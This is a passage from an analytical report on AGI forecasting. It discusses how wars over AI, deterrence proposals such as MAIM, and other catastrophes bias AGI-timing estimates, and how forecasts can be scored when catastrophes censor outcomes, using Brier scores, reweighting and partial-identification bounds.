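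States might start a war to stop a rival from building AGI first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and lists possible steps, from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. If one of these attacks grew into a war that ended civilization, the catastrophe would have happened because AGI looked near.

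Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are mainly concerned with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would probably come after AGI, and a war that broke out once AGI existed would belong to an AGI-first history. But states might act before AGI exists. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name fully autonomous AI research as an activity that would justify sabotage, and AI might be able to do such research before it could do all other intellectual work.

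Several critics at the research institute RAND think MAIM would make war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from building superintelligence, whatever doctrine states adopt, and that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

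Both sides of this policy dispute accept that fear of a rival's AI could lead to war. They differ more on how strong the link would be. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would look like the last chance to strike. If so, the danger of war would not jump just before AGI arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI systems doing their own research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years, which would make such a jump more likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If leaders stopped expecting this, the link would weaken even if AI progress stayed the same.

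*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires. Poor observation would probably cause more wars by mistake, which would raise the catastrophe rate. But many of those wars would happen while AGI was still far off, so the link between AI progress and catastrophe would be weaker.

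Deterrence could also work, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that it would then slow both sides. Worlds with stable deterrence would get AGI later and have fewer wars, while worlds without it would get AGI and war sooner, so the link would again be positive. The same paper warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. In that case deterrence would delay AGI while making a catastrophe more likely, so the link would be negative.

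### Wars that slow AI down

Ordinary wars can create a negative link too. In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported structural damage and disrupted power. The defence institute RUSI described this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure and said Iran very probably chose the targets deliberately (*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*). By October, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) had also reported attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine.

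If some worlds are more warlike, they may lose data centres and chip factories more often, get AGI later, and also be more likely to end in a catastrophic war. Catastrophes would then mostly remove worlds where AGI was far off, and a forecaster who assumed that catastrophe and AGI timing were independent would underestimate how long AGI would have taken without a catastrophe. The delays may be small, though. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, calls it misguided to see the March strikes as the end of the Gulf's AI ambitions. War can also speed up AI if governments respond by spending more on it.

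| What differs between worlds | Effect on AGI | Effect on catastrophe | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress, with weak safeguards | Sooner | Sooner | Positive |
| Rivals who attack when AGI looks near | None until the attack | Comes shortly before AGI would have | Positive |
| Stable deterrence | Later | Later | Positive |
| Frequent ordinary wars | Later | Sooner | Negative |
| AI that helps prevent disasters | Sooner | Later | Negative |

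All five causes could operate at once. The positive ones seem stronger for the next few decades, because the same few governments and companies are involved in both the AI race and the rivalries that might lead to a great war. Someone who expects AI to improve defences against pandemics faster than it helps attackers could reasonably conclude the opposite.

### A forecast made of ten probabilities

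Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders quantified the link between catastrophe and AI progress in a 2023 essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Their term means roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost. This is harder to achieve than AGI as defined in this report, because it includes physical work and limits the cost.

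| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| **First five steps together** | **1.06%** |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
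| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **Last five steps together** | **37.7%** |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The progress of 2025 and 2026 makes some of the first five figures look too low, but the structure of the calculation is still useful. In the comments under the essay, Sanders described it as the chance of developing transformative AGI with no derailments, multiplied by the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that is otherwise on track. In the notation used here, with C now standing for the date of a derailing event, this is

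F_A(t) = G_A(t) × P(A < C, given A ≤ t)

The first factor, 1.06%, is a latent probability. The second, 37.7%, depends on how the dates of AGI and catastrophe are linked, because it concerns only the worlds where AGI would otherwise have arrived in time. In the running example at year 50, the second factor is 82% if the dates are independent, 67% in the near-miss model, and 100% in the impossibility model, where catastrophes never occur in a world that would have had AGI.

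Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave reasons for assuming a mostly positive link between progress toward AGI and the risk of derailment. They expected a world on track for transformative AGI to face a higher risk of disruption by regulation, war and engineered pandemics, but a lower risk from natural pandemics. Historical records could not confirm how they divided their 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043 between the chance of AGI without derailment and the chance of avoiding derailment, even if the records could confirm the estimate itself. If derailments were always final, a 0.5% chance of AGI without derailment and an 80% chance of avoiding derailment would also give 0.4%.

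Most of their derailments are not final, however. Sanders expected the loss of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, to delay AGI by a handful of years. Under the definitions used here, a war with that effect makes A later but is not a catastrophe that hides it. The chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 if no final catastrophe came first is therefore much closer to their 0.4% than to their 1.06%, which assumes no wars, depressions, pandemics or restrictive regulation.

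The derailments behind the last five figures may not be independent. One commenter suggested that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had counted some of them twice, since the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were connected. Sanders answered that they had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not occur. If they succeeded, multiplying the figures is correct. If the figures are instead the separate chances of avoiding each derailment, the chance of avoiding all five could be anywhere from 15%, if no world suffered more than one, to 70%, if war and regulation derailed the same worlds and the smaller risks fell only on those.

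Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a depression at about 10% over 20 years and assumed that about half of depressions would derail AGI. Another commenter thought this overstated the risk, arguing that a severe depression was much less likely in a world where AI was already doing a large share of the work, and that past financial crises had not visibly slowed the growth of AI models. Both points concern the link between AI progress and catastrophe, and both raise the second factor, the chance that no catastrophe derails AGI.

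### Derailed and rerailed worlds

The AI researcher Richard Ngo's first objection to the calculation was that some of the later figures did not properly account for the earlier ones. Much of the analysis of war concerned an invasion of Taiwan, but a world that had massively expanded chip production would probably depend less on Taiwan. Heavy regulation would slow progress on algorithms and hardware, so a world that had completed the first five steps probably had not been heavily regulated. If those steps were finished by 2043, they would probably be finished shortly before then, leaving little time for anything to go wrong in between.

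Sanders accepted that their odds of a derailing war over Taiwan might be too high, but replied that the other two objections misread the condition. The later figures apply to worlds that would complete the first five steps if nothing derailed them, not to worlds that have completed them, so the condition is in effect about the latent date. On this reading, the first five steps no longer rule out regulation, and Ngo withdrew the firm objection to the 70%. The exchange shows how easily even readers who know the subject well can confuse "AGI arrived by 2043" with "AGI would have arrived by 2043".

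Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had also asked what the 70% for war was a probability of. Christiano's best guess was that it was the ratio between two AGI forecasts, one that accounted for the prospect of war and one that did not. For a final war, this ratio equals the second factor in the formula, F_A(t)/G_A(t). Christiano added that a list of things that could delay AGI should come with a list of things that could speed it up.

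Ngo turned this into a calculation. Besides the chance of derailment in a world on track, Ngo wanted the chance of "rerailment" in a world not on track, meaning that something equally extreme happens but speeds AI up. Ngo suggested an international race for AGI, an expensive superintelligence that supplies key breakthroughs, and very fast economic growth that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance, at least one happens with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With rounded figures, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is then

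0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 = 14%

This is more than 30 times the original answer. Even with a 1% chance for each rerailment, the result is about 3%. Ngo anticipated the objection that derailing is much easier than rerailing, because worlds on track are only barely on track while the others miss by decades. Ngo agreed that this followed from the essay's numbers, but pointed out that with 99% of worlds off track, even a small chance of rerailment accounts for most of the total.

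Sanders replied that the paper had not explicitly given any probability to such scenarios, and agreed that anyone who did would get much higher numbers. The 1.06% is therefore the chance of AGI in a world where nothing extreme happens, good or bad. A latent probability should leave out only the catastrophes, so if a race for AGI might begin, the distribution of A should include the date it would lead to.

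The rerailed worlds in Ngo's sum never face any derailment. If they have the same 38% chance of avoiding one as the others, the total is just under 6% instead of 14%. Their chance might be even lower, because a great-power war seems especially likely during an international race for AGI. Such a race would make both early AGI and early war more likely, so Ngo, like the essay, left out a positive correlation. Still, 6% is about 14 times the essay's answer. Ngo wrote that the key disagreement was over the method, not the derailments, and the arithmetic supports this. Removing every derailment raises the essay's 0.4% only to 1.06%, whereas a modest allowance for surprises that speed AI up raises it by an order of magnitude. Ngo added that whether the chance is closer to 3%, 30% or 60% depends mainly on the first five steps, and left that argument to others.

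### What other forecasts leave unstated

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders at least published both factors. Many forecasts give a single distribution for AGI without making clear whether it assumes that no catastrophe comes first. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that science continued without major negative disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The date moved so much in one year that 2047 is a poor guide to what researchers think in 2026, but the question's wording still matters because it excludes major disruptions from the forecast.

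With that wording, the 50% is a latent probability, and someone who quotes it as the chance that such AI will exist by 2047 has left out the chance that no major disruption comes first. If final catastrophes occur at 0.1% a year, this makes little difference. If "major negative disruption" includes the wars, pandemics and regulation that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered, and their 38% chance of avoiding them is right, the 50% becomes 19%. The survey did not specify which disruptions to exclude or what would prevent them, so respondents may have imagined quite different worlds.

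Forecasts on the site Metaculus are ambiguous in a different way. Forecasters there spread their probability over a range of dates for the arrival of general AI, which the site defines by a list of tests. Any probability after the last date goes into a single bin, which held 1.4% in August 2025. That bin combines worlds where AGI arrives very late, where it is impossible, and where a catastrophe comes first.

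If the forecasters were predicting what will actually happen, they gave a final catastrophe before AGI at most a 1.4% chance, which is strikingly low. If they were predicting when AGI would arrive barring catastrophe, the 1.4% gives no information about catastrophes. In the running example, on a scale that ended after 100 years, the bin should hold 36.7% on the first reading and, if the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent, 13.5% on the second. Separate bins for "later", "never possible" and "catastrophe first" would remove the ambiguity.

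### What a forecaster should declare

Anyone forecasting when AGI would have arrived without a catastrophe needs to state four things. The first is the cumulative incidence of AGI and of a final catastrophe, meaning the chance that each has happened first by a given date. The second is whether the dates of AGI and the catastrophe are positively or negatively linked, how strongly, and what is assumed to cause the link. The third is what the imagined catastrophe-free world is like, including what prevents the catastrophe and from when. The fourth is the probability that AGI would never arrive, broken down by reason.

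These declarations must be consistent. A forecaster who used constant observed rates of 2% and 1% and a Clayton copula with a positive link could not also say that AGI might be impossible, because those assumptions imply it would always arrive eventually. The forecaster could avoid the contradiction by describing worlds where AGI is possible separately from worlds where it is not.

For example, take the 6.7% probability of impossibility from the end of the previous section. Suppose that AGI arrives at 2% a year in running worlds where it is possible, that catastrophes strike at 1% a year in all worlds, and that AGI would have arrived at 4% a year after a catastrophe wherever it was possible. The declaration for the next 50 years would then be:

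| Declaration | Example |
|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | AGI first 48.3%, catastrophe first 26.8%, neither 24.9% |
| Link | Positive where AGI is possible: its rate after a catastrophe would have been twice the rate in running worlds, because rivals fight over AGI |
| Catastrophe-free world | From today on, every order to launch a final war fails for technical reasons, and governments otherwise behave as they would have |
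| Never | 1.0% physically impossible, 2.6% never affordable, 3.1% given up for good |
| Result: AGI would have arrived within 50 years | 64.3% |

A forecaster who disagrees with one assumption can change it and recalculate. For example, one who saw no link in the worlds where AGI is possible would replace the 4% with 2% and get 59.0%. Under the declaration, AGI was impossible in about 10% of the worlds that a catastrophe ended within 50 years and preempted in the other 90%. If catastrophes struck twice as often in worlds where AGI is impossible, the 10% would become 15%.

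## Which forecasts can be scored

We can count on scoring only part of a declaration like the one above. If a forecaster gives a 48.3% chance that AGI comes first within 50 years, we can wait 50 years and see whether it did. The same forecaster gives a 64.3% chance that AGI would have arrived by then without a catastrophe. We can score that forecast too unless a catastrophe comes first, in which case nobody will ever learn whether AGI would have arrived in time.

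### The Brier score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by "hedging". Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces f. The expected score is

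p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when f = p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Brier's own formula adds the squared distances for every possible outcome, which doubles the figures for a yes-or-no question. In the paper's example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

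Scoring a forecast requires a known outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2050 if no catastrophe comes first, and a final catastrophe strikes in 2040. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 if AGI would have arrived by 2050 and 0.49 if it would not have, but observed history cannot show which is correct.

One response is to cancel the question if a catastrophe comes first. Metaculus has a similar rule for paired questions that depend on whether some other event happens. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains that only the question that matches what happened gets a score. But cancelling changes which forecast has the best average score. In the running example, 74.1% of worlds avoid a final catastrophe for 50 years, either because AGI comes first (51.8%) or because neither event happens (22.3%). AGI has arrived in 69.9% of these worlds, so the best forecast is 69.9%. This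 is true under the independence, impossibility and near-miss models, although the latent probability is 63.2%, 51.8% and 77.5% under these models, respectively.

### Scoring what happens first

A forecast of which event comes first can be scored in every kind of history. For a given date, the forecaster gives the probabilities that AGI has come first, that a catastrophe has come first and that neither has happened yet. Brier's formula can score this forecast because it allows any number of outcomes. For example, a forecast for year 50 that gives 51.8% to AGI first, 25.9% to catastrophe first and 22.3% to neither scores 0.35 if AGI came first, 0.87 if a catastrophe did and 0.94 if neither had happened. Averaging the scores over many dates gives the integrated Brier score, which also tests the timing.

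Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, prove that a logarithmic score for forecasts of this kind is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities get the best expected score. Their score allows for patients who leave a study early, if leaving is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded characteristics. They treat a competing event as an outcome to predict, not as an early departure.

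The archivist could score forecasts in every world this way, but living people can score them only in worlds that avoided extinction. If every final catastrophe is an extinction, the best-scoring forecast of catastrophe in those worlds is 0%, and the best-scoring forecast of AGI within 50 years is again 69.9% rather than 51.8%. A forecaster who cared only about a public track record would therefore do well to ignore extinction.

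### Reweighting under independence

Medical statisticians often want to score forecasts of the latent date anyway. They usually reweight the cases that were not cut short, as Robins and Finkelstein did for the AIDS trial.

The following figures for the running example assume that the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent. A world has a 60.7% chance of escaping catastrophe for 50 years, so each world still running at year 50 counts as 1.65 worlds. A world that got AGI in year 10 counts as 1.11. With these weights, AGI has arrived in 63.2% of worlds by year 50, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.237 on average.

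Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive this reweighting from the principle that a forecast should be subjected to the same interruptions as the data, then scored against what the data contain. They prove that the resulting scores are proper if the interruptions are independent of the event among cases with the same characteristics. The weights must also come from a source other than the forecast being tested. In their experiments, methods that calculated weights from that forecast sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one. An AGI forecaster who graded the 2040 case using their own beliefs could cause the same problem, for instance by insisting that AGI had been due in 2041 and claiming the 0.09.

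### Exact bounds when the link is unknown

In October 2026, Komiyama and Matsuda, in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, worked out what the data show about a score if we assume nothing about the link. For a single date, they keep both possible scores for each interrupted case. The lower bound uses the better one every time and the upper bound uses the worse one. If f is the forecast probability that the event happens by date t, the gap between the bounds is

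width = average over all cases of |1 − 2f|, counting zero for cases not interrupted by t

For the 70% forecast, |1 − 2f| is 0.4, the difference between 0.09 and 0.49. In the running example, a catastrophe has come first in 25.9% of worlds by year 50, so the width is 0.259 × 0.4, or about 0.104.

| Forecast for year 50 | Score if AGI would have arrived | Score if not | Range of the average score |
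|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.179 to 0.283 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.203 to 0.436 |

The more confident the forecast, the less the record reveals about how good it was.

When a score averages over many dates, its bounds are narrower because each lost world has only one hidden AGI date. Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived passes 50% in 2045, the scoring period ends in 2060 and a catastrophe strikes in 2040. The forecast gets its best score if the hidden date is 2045. The date that gives the worst score is either just after the catastrophe or later than 2060. If we picked the worst outcome for each year separately, AGI would exist from 2040 to 2045 and then vanish, which no single date can produce.

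Comparing two forecasters also requires using the same hidden date for both. Suppose the 70% forecast is compared with one of 60%, whose average score is between 0.205 and 0.256. Neither forecaster can be ahead by more than about 0.026, because a world either has AGI for both of them or lacks it for both. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this constraint and suggests that either could be ahead by almost 0.08.

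This still doesn't show who did better. By the identity above, the forecaster closer to the true latent probability wins, so the 70% forecaster wins if that probability is above 65%, but Peterson's bounds allow anything from 51.8% to 77.7%. We can still settle some comparisons from the record. A forecast of 60% beats one of 40% whatever the link, because their midpoint, 50%, is below the whole range.

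Komiyama and Matsuda tested their bounds on simulated data, where they knew the hidden dates. The forecasts were exactly right, with a true score of about 0.153. The range between the bounds contained this score in all 15 combinations of link and interruption rate. The range was about 0.02 wide when 10% of cases were interrupted and 0.12 to 0.14 wide when half were.

The usual reweighting did worst with a strong negative link and 30% of cases interrupted. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true score in 64% of runs with 250 records, 38% with 500 and 12% with 1,000, because extra records narrowed the interval around the wrong value. It still ranked the correct forecast above a mistaken one in most comparisons, but its estimate of the difference between their scores was much less reliable.

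They then compared three standard prediction programs on real records of how long people took to find full-time work, cancel a music subscription or pay off a mortgage early.

| Records | Cases | Interrupted before the end | Width of the range for each score | Pairs ranked without assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 26 weeks | 3,343 | 56.3% | 0.138 to 0.150 | None |
| Music subscriptions, 365 days | 50,000 | 22.4% | 0.059 to 0.071 | None |
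| Mortgages, 60 months | 36,115 | 0.4% | 0.0011 to 0.0014 | All three |

Only the mortgage data, which had very few interruptions, supported the usual ranking. For the music subscriptions, reweighting separated all three pairs by more than sampling error, but the bounds supported none of those results. Komiyama and Matsuda note that independence is fairly plausible for the subscriptions, because the interruptions happened when the records stopped on a fixed date. That reason does not apply to wars over AI, which do not start on a fixed date.

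The running example, in which catastrophe comes first in 25.9% of worlds, most resembles the music data. If AGI still had a 2% chance of arriving each year, the annual chance of a final catastrophe would have to be about one in 8,000 for the 50-year share to fall to 0.4%, the figure in the mortgage data.

### A score that assumes a copula

*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2026) takes a middle course between assuming independence and assuming nothing. Its "dependent Brier score" uses an assumed copula, a model of how the event and interruption times depend on each other, to estimate the average date on which each interrupted case would have had the event. The method fills in that date and gives the case less weight if the interruption came early.

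Giving each lost world a single average AGI date can mislead. Under independence in the running example, the average wait for AGI is 50 years from any moment, so every world lost before year 50 would get an AGI date after year 50, but 44% of those worlds would have had AGI by year 50. The lower weights largely make up for this, bringing the implied share of worlds with AGI by year 50 to 64.7%, close to the correct 63.2%.

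Across 12 datasets with simulated event dates, the dependent score was 12% to 16% closer to the true score than reweighting was, but it was no better at ranking models. On a set of hospital records, reweighting found at least two of the three best models in 33 of 40 trials, compared with 13 for the dependent score.

Lillelund and colleagues accept that nobody can identify the true copula, and they recommend reporting results under several. This is good advice for AGI, because the choice of copula can change which forecast scores better. Under independence, the latent probability is 63.2%, and a 60% forecast scores better than a 70% forecast. Under a Clayton copula with θ = 2, the latent probability is 73.0%, and the 70% forecast scores better. Lillelund and colleagues also suggest choosing whichever copula fits the data best, but as in the pancreatic cancer example, the best fit depends on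 the shapes assumed for the latent distributions.

### Forecasters whom no score can separate

Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether AGI was possible in the worlds that catastrophes ended, because one believes the independence model and the other the impossibility model. Both models predict the same record, so any score based on that record will be identical for both forecasters, however many worlds it covers.

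The scorer picks the winner by choosing what to assume about the lost worlds. Reweighting puts the latent probability for year 50 at 63.2%, so the first forecaster beats the second, who announced 51.8%, by an average of 0.013. If we assumed instead that lost worlds would never have had AGI, the second would win by the same margin.

Someone certain that AGI is physically impossible must give 0% to AGI coming first. If AGI arrives, they get the worst possible score. If a catastrophe ends the world before year 50, even a week before AGI would have arrived, they get a perfect 0 on the question "will AGI come first by year 50?", while someone who answered 51.8% gets 0.27.

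### How to word a question

Metaculus advises question writers to ask about tangible, well-defined facts, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. The wording of a question about AGI determines both whether it has an answer and which probability forecasters should estimate.

| Question | Result if a final catastrophe strikes in year 14 | Best forecast in the running example |
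|---|---|---|
| Which will happen first by year 50: AGI, a final catastrophe or neither? | Catastrophe | 51.8%, 25.9%, 22.3% |
| Will AGI arrive by year 50, before any final catastrophe? | No | 51.8% |
| If there is no final catastrophe by year 50, will AGI have arrived? | Cancelled | 69.9% |
| Would AGI have arrived by year 50 without a catastrophe? | Unknown forever | 51.8% to 77.7%, depending on the link |

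A question writer who wants to score forecasts should use one of the first three and say which. The terms also need observable tests. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and anyone can check an announcement. "Final catastrophe" is harder to test, because survivors of a collapse cannot know that it is permanent. A question could instead use a threshold, such as the death of half the world's population within five years. The answer options should be observable too. "Neither by 2100" can resolve, while "AGI is impossible" can only record an opinion.

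Vague exceptions make a question hard to score even if civilization survives. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey, whose answer choices started at the year 2012, that told experts to assume science continued "without major negative disruption". The late-2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) set the same condition. Someone who had confidently forecast human-level AI by 2022 could argue that COVID-19 was such a disruption and that the forecast never applied. Listing the events that would void the question and naming a judge would prevent this.

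Short deadlines also help, because they leave less time for a catastrophe to remove the people who would do the scoring. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who expects it within ten years probably disagree about what AI will be able to do in two years, and a question about a particular test will have an answer by then. Questions about smaller disasters can test part of a forecaster's view of how AI progress and catastrophe are linked. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of a military attack on a data centre next year if AI passes a certain test this year, and the chance if it does not.
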